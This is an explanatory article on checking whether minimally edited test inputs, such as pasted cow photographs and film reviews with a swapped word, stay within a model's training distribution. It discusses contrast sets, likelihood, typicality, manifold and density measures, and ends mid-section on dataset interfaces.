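# Measuring whether edited test inputs remain within the training distribution

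## Why edited test inputs are checked for naturalness

Minimal-edit testing is a way to find out which parts of an input a trained model uses. A tester changes one thing in a real input and compares the model's outputs on the original and the edited input. If the outputs differ, the tester usually concludes that the model relied on whatever the edit changed.

That conclusion can be wrong. Statisticians treat a model's training examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. An edit can turn an ordinary input into one that this distribution would almost never produce, and models often behave erratically on such inputs. Many testers therefore also compute a naturalness score, which is any number meant to measure how well an input fits the training distribution.

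### A cow and a film review

A tester might check an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures, by editing a photograph of a cow in a pasture, replacing the pasture with a beach and leaving the cow unchanged. The example is based on real photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which lists the labels a commercial service gave to pictures of cows. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "Water", "Beach" and "Seashore", but no animal. The photographs showed different cows, so the light, pose and distance varied along with the scenery. Editing a single photograph is meant to remove that problem.

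The second example is a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of reviews while keeping them coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed only one word and the star rating, replacing "worst" with "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raising the rating from 3 to 8. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the revised ones.

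In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of editing into a general procedure. A contrast set is a group of inputs that are all close to one real test input but usually have a different correct label. Experts on the dataset write them by hand, without consulting a model's outputs. The idea comes from the minimal pair in linguistics, two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat". For film reviews, the language model BERT scored 93.8% on the original test items and 84.2% on the edited ones.

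Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves to check whether the edited reviews were simply harder or noisier. They were almost as accurate on the edited reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%). This shows that the edited reviews still made sense to people, but they may still have differed from BERT's training data.

### Two readings of a changed output

Suppose a classifier gives the label "cow" a probability of 0.97 on the pasture picture and 0.30 on the beach picture. The probability may have dropped either because the model relied on the pasture or because the beach picture is unlike its training data.

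Two classifiers could produce exactly these outputs for different reasons. Classifier A learned in training to associate grass around an animal with the label "cow", and the edit removed the grass. Classifier B does not use the background, but the editing software left a hard outline around the cow. No training photograph has such an outline, and it disrupts the features B uses to recognise animals. A tester who has only the numbers 0.97 and 0.30 cannot tell A from B. Repeating the test on a thousand photographs will not help if the software leaves an outline on every one. The difference matters because only A will fail on real photographs of cows on beaches.

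The film review example has the same ambiguity. If replacing "worst" with "wildest" moves the classifier's output from clearly negative to uncertain, the classifier may have relied on "worst". The output may also have changed because the edited review is unusual. Hardly anyone would call a scene one of the wildest ever and then complain about it for the next four sentences.

An experiment on image backgrounds shows that the problem is real. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted pictures from the ImageNet collection into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out the main object in each picture and pasted it onto the background of another picture, either from the same class or from a class picked at random. Cutting and pasting affects both versions, but only a random-class background can suggest the wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of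 two networks that share a design, ResNet-50, but were trained on different pictures.

| Training pictures | Original test pictures | Pasted, same-class background | Pasted, random-class background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original images and those with random-class backgrounds, so they look equally dependent on scenery by that comparison alone, but they differ in the same-class column. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 points when the background is replaced with another from the same class, and only 6.0 more when the new background comes from a random class. The network trained on nine classes loses 6.4 points and then 14.3 more.

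Xiao and colleagues count only the gap between the two pasted versions as dependence on background, because pasted pictures can contain rough edges and traces of the old scenery. Their measure is probably conservative. A background from another dog picture may lack the lawn or sofa that helped the network recognize the original dog, so part of the 13.9 points could also reflect dependence on background.

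Newer editing tools leave fewer visible traces, but they make other mistakes. *LANCE* (2023) describes a method that generates edited test photographs from changes to a caption. Fifteen people rated 50 of these images for realism, with an average score of 4.2 out of 5. Background edits had the lowest success rating, partly because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers built from image generators, which choose the caption under which the generator best reconstructs a picture. These classifiers lost far more accuracy on pictures with altered backgrounds than a conventional image-and-text model did. The paper attributes the loss to heavy reliance on background. However, some of the test pictures had backgrounds with deliberately conflicting colours or textures, and a classifier that handles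 odd pictures badly would also lose accuracy on those.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random changes to prompts lowered accuracy in all seven language models tested, although the drop was not statistically significant for one of them. Accuracy fell by 6.87% in GPT-5-nano and by 35.68% in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. A tester who changes one meaningful word and sees a similar drop therefore still knows little about that word's effect.

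A strange input does not always change the output. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading language models on programming tasks. When 90% of a prompt was deleted, roughly 85% of the resulting programs still passed the original tests. So if an edited input has a poor naturalness score and the output changes, strangeness may have caused the change, but the score does not prove it.

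### The criticism of feature-removal tests

Researchers in explainability, the study of why a model gave a particular output, faced a more severe version of the same problem. Many of their methods score each pixel or word by its importance to a prediction. A common way to check these scores was to remove the highest-scoring features and see whether accuracy fell.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued that a classifier's accuracy can fall on edited inputs either because the edit removes useful information or because it shifts the inputs to a different distribution. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with an average colour. The accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%.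 Most of the useful information had evidently survived, but the original classifier could not use it in the altered pictures.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument incomplete. They say that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features unambiguously caused the prediction to change. Asking what the model would have done if its training data had included such inputs means asking about a different model.

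Their own argument is that a model's response to an input unlike its training data can fail to show what the model learned from data, which is what people want to know when they ask which words matter to it. Suppose engineers train BERT to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester measures each word's importance by swapping it for a blank placeholder. Every word is then compared with the same baseline, the model's output for the placeholder. Because the placeholder never occurred in the sentiment training, that output depends largely on the model's initial weights and the settings of the training run.

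Hase and colleagues also showed that the way words are removed affects accuracy. They removed random words from sentences in several ways and measured BERT's accuracy on a sentiment task. With the same share of words removed, setting a word's internal vector to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the word with the placeholder.

The edit to the cow picture caused the drop from 0.97 to 0.30 in both imagined classifiers. The tester wants to know whether the drop reflects something the model learned from its training pictures, as in A, or a response to a kind of picture it learned nothing about, as in B. Designers of automatic editing tools took up this concern early. For instance, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing* (2020) requires edits to be fluent so that the prediction cannot change because the text falls outside the distribution.

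### Density, log-likelihood and embeddings

Text consists of separate symbols, so a distribution over reviews can give every possible review a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Pictures are usually treated as lists of continuous brightness values. Any one exact picture then has probability zero, so it is more useful to measure density, which is probability per unit of volume. Multiplying the density at a picture by the volume of a small region around it gives roughly the probability of landing in that region. Unlike a probability, density can exceed 1. For example, a number spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that range.

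Nobody knows the true training distribution of photographs or reviews, so testers rely on a scorer, a model that computes the naturalness score and may be separate from the model under test. One type of scorer is a generative model, which assigns a probability or density to any input. The logarithm of that value is the log-likelihood. Logarithms turn long products of small numbers into sums, which are easier to handle. Suppose an edit changes "worst" to "wildest" after the words "one of the" in a review, and a language model assigns "worst" a probability of 0.02 and "wildest" 0.0002. The natural logarithms are about −3.9 and −8.5, so the edit lowers the review's log-likelihood by 4.6 at that word. It may also change the probabilities of the words that follow.

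An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network uses to represent an input. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to have embeddings close together, so a tester can measure how far the beach cow's embedding is from those of the training photographs without estimating any density.

### Thresholds and AUROC

A tester classifies an input by comparing its score with a threshold. Inputs on one side count as in-distribution, meaning plausibly drawn from the training distribution, and inputs on the other side count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, set their threshold so that 99% of original sentences counted as in-distribution. When they replaced important words with a marker for "unknown word", over 97% of the altered sentences counted as OOD for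 one of their two language models. Fewer than 2% did for the other model, which they had trained further on the same task. The classification of an edited input can thus depend heavily on which model computes the score.

Any threshold can flag an ordinary input or miss an OOD one, and moving it to reduce one error increases the other. The usual summary over all thresholds is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If higher scores mean more unusual inputs, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives reference values of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

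If a detector gives three ordinary photographs scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two badly pasted pictures scores of 0.4 and 0.9, there are six ways to pair a pasted picture with an ordinary one. The picture at 0.9 scores higher than all three ordinary photographs, and the picture at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The pasted picture therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Yet a threshold of 0.5 would flag one ordinary photograph and miss one pasted picture. A good AUROC describes how well a detector performs on two groups of inputs, and can't establish whether a particular edited picture is in-distribution.

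Training data alone is also not enough to estimate the best possible score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that this score is an input's density among OOD inputs divided by its density among in-distribution inputs. No other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Training data can help estimate only the second density. The first depends on what kind of unusual input the tester expects, and pasted cows are unusual in a different way from reviews with a swapped word.

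### The scores and their questions

Scores in common use differ in what they measure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the case of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may label an aeroplane with great confidence, because the aeroplane happens to share some feature that separates cats from dogs. A detector that looks for unsure predictions would let the aeroplane through. The main kinds of score, with the question that each one addresses, are these:

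- Log-likelihood: how much probability or density does a generative model assign to this exact input?
- Typicality: is the input's log-likelihood close to the average for the training distribution?
- Perplexity: how badly does a language model predict the text, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words)?
- Embedding distance: how far is the input's vector from the vectors of training inputs?
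- Classifier-based OOD detectors: how unsure is a classifier about which of its labels applies, or how unusual are its internal features?
- Realism judges: can a person or a model tell the edited input from a real one?

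## What "within the training distribution" can mean

A tester who calls an edited photograph in-distribution could mean at least six things. Each definition relates an input x to a distribution P, and the same input can satisfy some definitions and fail others.

### Six definitions

- Support: every region around x, however small, has positive probability under P.
- High density: the density at x is above a threshold. Testers often choose the threshold so that the inputs above it hold 95% of the probability.
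- Typical set: the log-likelihood of x is close to the average log-likelihood of samples from P. That average with its sign reversed is the entropy of P.
- Manifold: x is close to a surface that contains nearly all samples but has far fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs, as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.
- Nearness to training examples: the distance from x to the closest training inputs is below a threshold.
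- Indistinguishability: nobody, using any method, could tell inputs made in the way x was made from samples of P.

Requiring only that an input lie within the distribution's support is usually too weak a test to be useful. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so no number lies outside its support. Language models likewise assign some probability to every string, including a film review made of random letters.

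High density is a stricter criterion, but Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution's probability. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one such region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, another contains everything below 1.64, and a third contains everything except the numbers between −0.063 and 0.063, so it excludes the mean. Choosing the points of highest density gives the first region, but the result depends on how the tester represents the inputs, because a change of coordinates can change which points are densest.

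The training examples are a finite sample, so an input can be within the training distribution without being near any of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines in-distribution data by what the training set contains and implies, and notes that the set can have "holes". For example, a collection of cat and dog pictures may lack some breeds. A photograph of a missing breed could then be far from every training example, even though the process that produced the collection could easily have produced it.

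*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) formally treats an input as in-distribution if the training source generated it, whatever it looks like. By that standard every edited input is OOD, which the tester already knows. Indistinguishability is a more useful criterion because it depends on whether the edit left a detectable trace.

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose an observer sees one picture, equally likely to be real or edited, and must say which it is. According to a formula cited in *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024), the best possible observer is right with probability one half plus half the distance between the distributions of real and edited pictures. If the distance is 0.2, that observer is right 60%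 of the time.

### The centre of a Gaussian

If you draw 1,000 independent numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and use them as the brightness values of a small picture, you get noise. The density is highest where all the values are 0, which is a plain grey picture, but in practice nobody will ever draw anything like it. The squared distance of a sample from this central point is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so the distance is close to the square root of 1,000, or 31.6. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the centre.

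Density falls with distance from the centre, but ordinary samples lie at a distance of about 31.6 because there is far more space there than near the centre. *StressDream* (2026) gives the negative log-density per value as ½ log(2π) + r²/(2D), where r is the distance from the centre and D is the number of values. With natural logarithms, this is 0.92 at the centre and 1.42 at a distance of 31.6. Over 1,000 values, this difference of 0.5 per value makes the density at the centre about 10^217 times that of an ordinary sample.

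The grey picture is therefore in the high-density region but outside the typical set. It also counts as near the training examples, because it lies at the centre, about 31.6 from each of them, while two training examples are usually about 44.7 apart.

Examples like this one have led researchers to prefer the typical set. *SCOPED* (2025), for instance, describes a detector that treats a single input as OOD if it falls outside the typical set. Theis shows that membership in this set depends only on an input's distance from the centre, because the density of such a Gaussian depends only on that distance. A picture with one value of 31.6 and 999 zeros is therefore typical, and so is a photograph of a cow if its contrast is adjusted to give the right distance.

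### A run of heads

Theis makes the same two points with coins. If a coin is slightly biased towards heads, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Yet a programmer whose simulated coin produced only heads would suspect a bug.

If the coin is exactly fair, every sequence of N tosses has probability 2^−N, so its negative log-probability is N bits, which is also the entropy. The typical set therefore contains every sequence, including the one that is all heads. Distance to earlier samples doesn't distinguish the all-heads sequence from random ones either, because a sequence of 1,000 heads differs from a random sequence in about 500 places, which is also about how much two random sequences differ from each other.

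Counting heads helps, because exactly four heads in ten tosses has a probability of 210 in 1,024, while ten heads has a probability of only 1 in 1,024. But a sequence that alternates between heads and tails passes this check. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, suggest also checking the longest run of heads, which is about 10 heads long in 1,000 fair tosses but only 1 in the alternating sequence. Testers can keep adding checks, but Theis notes that adding one for each particular sequence would reject all of them, since every sequence is equally improbable.

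The table applies the six definitions to both cases. For indistinguishability, it assumes a source that always produces the input in question.

| Definition | Centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian | 1,000 heads from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Support | In | In |
| High density | In | All sequences tie |
| Typical set | Out | In |
| Manifold | No such surface | No such surface |
| Nearness to training examples | In | As near as any other run |
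| Indistinguishability | Out | Out |

### From "improbable" to "not from P"

Testers who flag inputs with a low log-likelihood rely on an argument like this:

1. Inputs drawn from P usually have a high probability under P.
2. The edited input x has a low probability under P.
3. Therefore x probably did not come from P.

The first premise is false in general. Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10^−301, and one of them has to occur. A weaker premise, that inputs drawn from P usually have a log-likelihood near the average, is true for long runs of independent draws. It lets a tester reject inputs far from the average but gives no reason to accept the rest. Theis says that typicality may be necessary for realism but is clearly not sufficient.

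Theis also objects to using probability or typicality to infer whether x came from P. Both describe x on the assumption that it came from P, which is what the tester is trying to establish. The tester needs the probability that P is the source, given x, and that depends on how well other sources would explain x.

Suppose that one coin in 1,000 has heads on both sides and the rest are fair. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it ten times, and gets ten heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1/1,024 and a two-headed coin always does, so the odds that the coin is two-headed are 1,024 to 999, or about even. If the tosses instead give HHTTTHTHTT, the coin must be fair, because the sequence contains tails. Yet a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce this sequence as ten heads. Two results with the same probability under P, here the fair coin's distribution, can therefore lead to very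 different conclusions about whether they came from P.

Taken literally, the objection would count against every significance test, since statisticians begin each one by assuming the hypothesis they may reject. These tests work well when someone chooses a measurement to detect a particular failure, such as counting heads to detect a biased coin. A threshold on log-likelihood isn't designed to detect any particular failure. People who test edited inputs often know which failures to expect, such as seams, blurred patches or broken grammar, so they are in a better position than the general argument suggests. Theis's own proposal, the universal critic, compares P with a mixture of all computable alternatives, which no computer can calculate exactly.

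### How widely the likelihood of photographs varies

The typical set is a useful idea only if most samples have nearly the same log-likelihood. This is true of Gaussian noise, where the log-likelihood is a sum of many independent terms. *Entropy-Based Dimension-Free Convergence and Loss-Adaptive Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly assumes that the code lengths (negative log-probabilities) of natural images "cluster around a typical value".

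Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found no such clustering in pixels. They trained a network to estimate the density of ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels. Part of the training was ordinary denoising, in which a network learns what small changes make a noisy picture more likely. Denoising alone does not determine how the densities of two very different pictures compare, so they added a second objective that keeps the estimates consistent across noise levels. With enough noise, the distribution of pictures becomes a Gaussian of known density, which sets the scale for the estimates at lower noise levels.

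They report log-density in decibels per dimension (dB/dim). Each picture has 4,096 pixels, so an increase of 10 dB/dim multiplies the density by 10^4,096. The 50,000 test pictures spanned 34.4 dB/dim, so the density of the most likely picture was about 10^14,000 times that of the least likely. High-density pictures showed small objects on blank backgrounds, while low-density ones were full of fine texture.

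Pictures with such low densities still occur because there are so many of them. The probability of sampling a picture with a given density is that density multiplied by the volume of all the pictures that share it. There are far more ways to arrange thick foliage than to place a small object on a white background, and Guth and colleagues conclude that these differences in volume almost cancel the differences in density.

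A Gumbel curve, which has a long tail towards high densities, fits the results well. The fitted curve has a mean of 11.4 dB/dim and a standard deviation of about 4.1, compared with about 0.05 for Gaussian noise with the same number of pixels. According to the curve, only a fifth of real photographs lie within 1 dB/dim of the mean, so a narrow typical set would exclude most of them. A set that included 95% would have to extend about 8 dB/dim on either side of the mean. An edit could then make an average picture 10^1,000 times less likely, a drop of 2.4 dB/dim, without moving it outside the set.

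The rarity of a subject, by contrast, hardly affects density. Guth and colleagues show this with two classes of picture, each spread evenly over its own region. The density in each region is the frequency of the class divided by the region's volume, and in high dimensions the volume matters far more. If cows on beaches were 1,000 times rarer than cows in pastures but just as varied, their density would be only 0.007 dB/dim lower, which is less than the uncertainty of about 0.1 dB/dim in the network's estimates. Sand and sky are also often smoother than grass, so moving a cow to a beach could easily raise the picture's density.

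The evidence for the wide spread is good. When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 pictures, the networks gave nearly the same log-densities. They could still share a bias, although their good average likelihood on test pictures suggests that any such bias is small. The spread was also skewed towards high densities for photographs of faces and for another common image collection, though the Gumbel curve fitted these less closely. The estimates for unusual pictures are much less secure. Guth and colleagues warn that training does not control the network's output outside the support of the data, so that output may be unreliable for detecting OOD inputs. The assumption about code lengths also concerns images compressed into discrete codes, which they did not study.

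### How many dimensions photographs have

The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a surface with few dimensions. A common argument for it is that gradually changing the pose or expression of a face gives plausible faces, while averaging two photographs of faces pixel by pixel rarely does. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) makes this argument but cautions that the surface may not be smooth or have the same number of dimensions everywhere.

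Guth and colleagues measured the number of dimensions around individual photographs. They added noise to a picture and calculated how much of it a denoiser failed to remove. If the plausible pictures nearby form a flat surface, a perfect denoiser can remove noise that points away from the surface, but not noise that points along it. The remaining squared error, divided by the variance of the noise, equals the number of dimensions of the surface.

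At the same noise level, some photographs had few dimensions and others had nearly all 4,096, and this was true over a wide range of noise levels. Photographs with high density tended to have few dimensions, while textured ones tended to have many. The number of dimensions also changed with the noise level, so a photograph has no single dimension. The results for the weakest noise are less meaningful because digital pictures store brightness in steps that are coarser than the noise.

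Some researchers model the data as several surfaces instead of one. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces with different numbers of dimensions. This would explain variation between classes, but density and texture can also vary widely among photographs of the same class.

The estimated dimension also depends on the method used. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods applied to 6,742 pictures of the handwritten digit 1 gave estimates from 7.9 to 84.7, although seven were below 16. For photographs of a sculpted face that differed only in lighting and two aspects of camera position, the expected answer was 3, and the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7.

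Distance from the manifold is a stricter test for some photographs than for others. When a photograph shows a cow against an empty sky, few small changes produce another plausible picture, so even a faint seam may move it off the manifold. The same seam might go undetected if the cow were in tall grass, where almost any small change produces a plausible picture.

### One input or a whole set

A set of inputs can be unnatural even if each input in it is natural. Theis gives the example of an image generator that always produces the same convincing picture. Someone who saw the picture once would have no reason to doubt it, but would know something was wrong after seeing it several times. A score computed separately for each picture would stay the same however often the picture appeared.

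Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, measured this kind of failure in collections of synthetic pictures. They used the density model of Guth and colleagues to rank each synthetic picture among real photographs on a scale from 0 to 1. If a collection matches the real photographs in density, its ranks are spread evenly. The ranks of pictures from one generator, set to follow its instructions very closely, were too concentrated, although the individual pictures could be plausible. An editing tool that placed every cow on much the same empty beach would have a similar fault, and a classifier's accuracy on the edited pictures would mostly measure its performance on that beach.

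Large sets also reveal traces of editing that are too weak to detect reliably in a single picture. Suppose that a slight blur occurs in 50% of real photographs and 60% of edited ones, and that the two groups are otherwise identical. An observer who sees one picture can classify it correctly at most 55% of the time. In a set of 1,000 pictures, however, the observer would expect about 500 blurred ones if the pictures were real and 600 if they were edited, with a standard deviation of only about 16, so the difference would be obvious.

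Hamdi and Gündüz reach the stricter conclusion that if realism means that two distributions match, it makes no sense to call a single picture realistic, because only the process that generates the pictures can match a distribution. They describe "batched critics", tests that examine several samples together, as a compromise between judging one picture and judging the whole distribution.

The right meaning depends on the tester's claim. To explain why a classifier mislabelled one edited photograph, a tester needs to know whether that photograph is unusual. If the claim is that accuracy fell by three points over 1,000 edited photographs, the tester also has to consider the set as a whole, since a faint trace of editing shared by all of them could produce a small average drop. Checking only the set is also risky, because a few badly damaged photographs may hardly affect its overall statistics.

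### Whose distribution

All six definitions depend on P, and testers do not always say which P they mean. Theis notes that a handwritten digit is realistic as a sample from a collection of digits but not as a sample from natural photographs. In minimal-edit testing, P could refer to at least three things: the training data of the model under test, the training data of the scorer, or the inputs that people find natural.

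The first is usually the relevant one, because the tester worries that the model was trained on nothing like the edited input. It is not always the same as the published dataset, because many engineers randomly crop, recolour or partly cover pictures during training. A photograph with a grey rectangle across it is quite ordinary for a model trained this way. Similarly, the pictures in which Hooker and colleagues replaced most of the pixels were OOD for the original classifier but in-distribution for the network trained on such pictures, although people would find them strange regardless of which network was used.

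People can also miss a departure that affects a model. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists adversarial examples among the shifts that affect inputs but not labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to mislead a model, often too slightly for a person to see.

A model can have more than one training distribution. BERT was first trained on books and Wikipedia, and other researchers then trained it further on film reviews. The review in which a worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" might be unusual in one of these distributions but not in the other.

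An input's score depends on the scorer's distribution, which is why Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's two language models could disagree so widely. Choi and colleagues replaced log-densities with ranks partly to make their results less dependent on the scale of one density model, but they acknowledge that a different scorer may also order the pictures differently. A scorer trained on other data can still be useful, provided the tester has some reason to think the same inputs are unusual for both the scorer and the tested model.

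Even the word "distribution" varies in meaning. Yang and colleagues explain that most research on OOD detection counts an input as OOD only if it belongs to none of the classes in the training data. By that definition, a cow on a beach is in-distribution for any classifier with a "cow" label, and so is a cow with a hard outline left by editing software. Researchers use this convention because users want a classifier to cope with new scenery and to decline only when no label fits. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject any input that differs from its training data. Testers of edited inputs also need this broader definition of OOD, since they often keep the correct label fixed and want to know what else has changed.

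### When the training data is secret

The developers of many leading language models do not disclose their training text. Without it, a tester cannot measure how close an edited review is to the training examples, draw real samples to compare it with, or set a threshold that 99% of training texts would pass. Testers usually use a public collection of text instead, and can then conclude only that the edited review is unusual compared with that collection.

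The tested model can also be used to score the edited input, if its developer provides the probabilities it assigns to text. These probabilities measure how strongly the model expected the edited words, which is relevant to how it will respond, but not how common such text was in training. Developers usually train a language model further after its initial training, for example to follow instructions, and this changes the probabilities.

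When a model's training data is undisclosed, it is also hard to rule out that the model has already seen the test inputs. Kaushik and colleagues published their edited reviews in 2019, and later models may have trained on them. Such a review would be as close to the training data as an input can be, but the model's answer might reflect memory of that review more than how it generally uses the edited word.

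## Intended rarity and accidental damage

To test whether a classifier relies on scenery, a tester has to separate two things that usually occur together in its training pictures, such as cows and grass. When they appear together, a classifier that recognises cows and one that recognises grass give the same answers. The informative pictures show one without the other, and are rare because the two are correlated. If the tester accepted only edits that left a picture as probable as before, they could replace one pasture with another but could not move the cow to a beach.

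A fully in-distribution input is therefore the wrong target for such an edit, because the tester needs the intended rarity and wants to avoid only the accidental damage. Intended rarity is the unusual combination of features that the tester set out to create, here a cow on a beach. Accidental damage is any other departure from natural inputs that the edit introduced, such as a hard outline or a shadow that points the wrong way.

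The same oddity can be intended rarity or accidental damage, depending on the test. The worker who replaced "worst" with "wildest" wanted a coherent positive review, so the complaints left in the text are accidental damage. A tester who wants to know whether one strong word outweighs the rest of a review would create that conflict deliberately. Auditors who test AI systems in simulations face a related trade-off, because the rare opportunity they want to test can make a simulation look artificial.

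### Splitting the log-likelihood

If a picture clearly shows one object on one background, its log-likelihood is a sum:

log p(image) = log p(object, background) + log p(image | object, background)

The rarity term, log p(object, background), depends on how often the object and background occur together in training. The image term, log p(image | object, background), is the log-density of a given image among images of that combination. Intended rarity lowers the rarity term, while accidental damage usually lowers the image term.

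*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) factors a distribution this way for any number of attributes. It assumes that a shift changes how often attributes occur together, but not the process that turns them into pictures. A good edited picture would fit that assumption, because the same process could have produced it from the new combination of attributes.

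Suppose that 60% of the cows in the training pictures stand in pasture and 0.5% on a beach. Moving a cow from pasture to beach produces a combination that is 120 times rarer, so the rarity term falls by log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits.

Part of that 6.9-bit difference arises because beaches are rarer than pastures overall. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) removes this part. It is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. If 3% of all training pictures show pasture, pasture is 20 times as common in cow pictures as in the whole set, which gives a PMI of 4.3 bits. If 2% of all training pictures show a beach, beaches are a quarter as common in cow pictures, and the PMI is −2 bits. The difference between the two PMIs, 6.3 bits, is the part of the 6.9 bits that comes from the unusual pairing of cows with beaches.

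Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured the PMI of word pairs in the captions of 400 million pictures used to train a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They then generated 200,000 pictures that each combined an ImageNet class with another object or property. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. But Qu and Xie acknowledge that the image generator, which also learned from a collection of pictures, may handle uncommon combinations poorly. If so, accidental damage would increase with intended rarity, and both could contribute to the 14-point gap.

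Their other experiment is less open to this objection. They pasted small pictures of objects onto real photographs, using the same method for common and rare pairs, and still found a gap of 10 points. Further training on pictures made this way reduced the gap to 1 point on new pictures of the same kind, but hardly changed the pattern on the generated ones. The model may have learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at unusual combinations.

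### Why a whole-image score can hide the rarity

Researchers often report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of input values, so a lower number means a more likely input. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a change of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits in total. That is more than four times the increase from moving the cow to the beach, which is 0.002 bits per dimension. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, 0.01 bits per dimension is about 1,500 bits.

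A whole-image score is also a poor measure of damage, because the image term depends on the scenery. Smooth beaches tend to score better than grass, so an edit that replaces grass with beach could add a seam and still improve the score. The averages in this table are invented to illustrate this.

| Pictures | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Original cows in pasture | 3.60 |
| Edited cows on a beach | 3.45 |
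| Real cows on a beach | 3.30 |

The edited pictures look more natural than the originals, which are real photographs of cows in pasture. Real photographs of cows on beaches are a better reference because they show the same combination as the edited pictures, so the rarity term cancels out. The remaining difference of 0.15 bits per dimension, about 460 bits per picture, comes from the image term alone. It may reflect damage or another difference between the groups, such as the size of the cows.

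### Real photographs of the rare combination

The reference photographs can also show whether the classifier fails on unedited images. If it misses real cows on beaches about as often as edited ones, editing seams are unlikely to explain the errors. Beery and colleagues found such beach photographs, and their main experiment used only unedited pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. In that experiment, a classifier mislabelled 19% of animals at the camera locations where it had trained and 41% at new locations in the same region.

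Nobody had edited these pictures, so editing damage cannot explain the increase. But the new locations also differed in lighting, vegetation and sometimes camera type. A result is therefore much more convincing if it appears with both edited and unedited photographs.

The main difficulty is finding enough photographs. In a class with 1,000 training pictures, 0.5% is five. If scores for real photographs of beach cows had a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, the average of five would have a standard error of 0.22, larger than the 0.15 difference in the table. With 50 photographs, it would be 0.07. Testers can also look outside the training data, where they may find combinations that never occur in it. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) assembled test sets of object combinations that were absent from a model's training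 data.

### One specified change

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) defines a more suitable target than "in-distribution": test pictures should match the training distribution except for one specified change. Its example shows how easily an unintended second change can occur. When the researchers asked an image generator for photographs of plates in the grass, an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them, so grass seemed to be a severe problem for the classifier.

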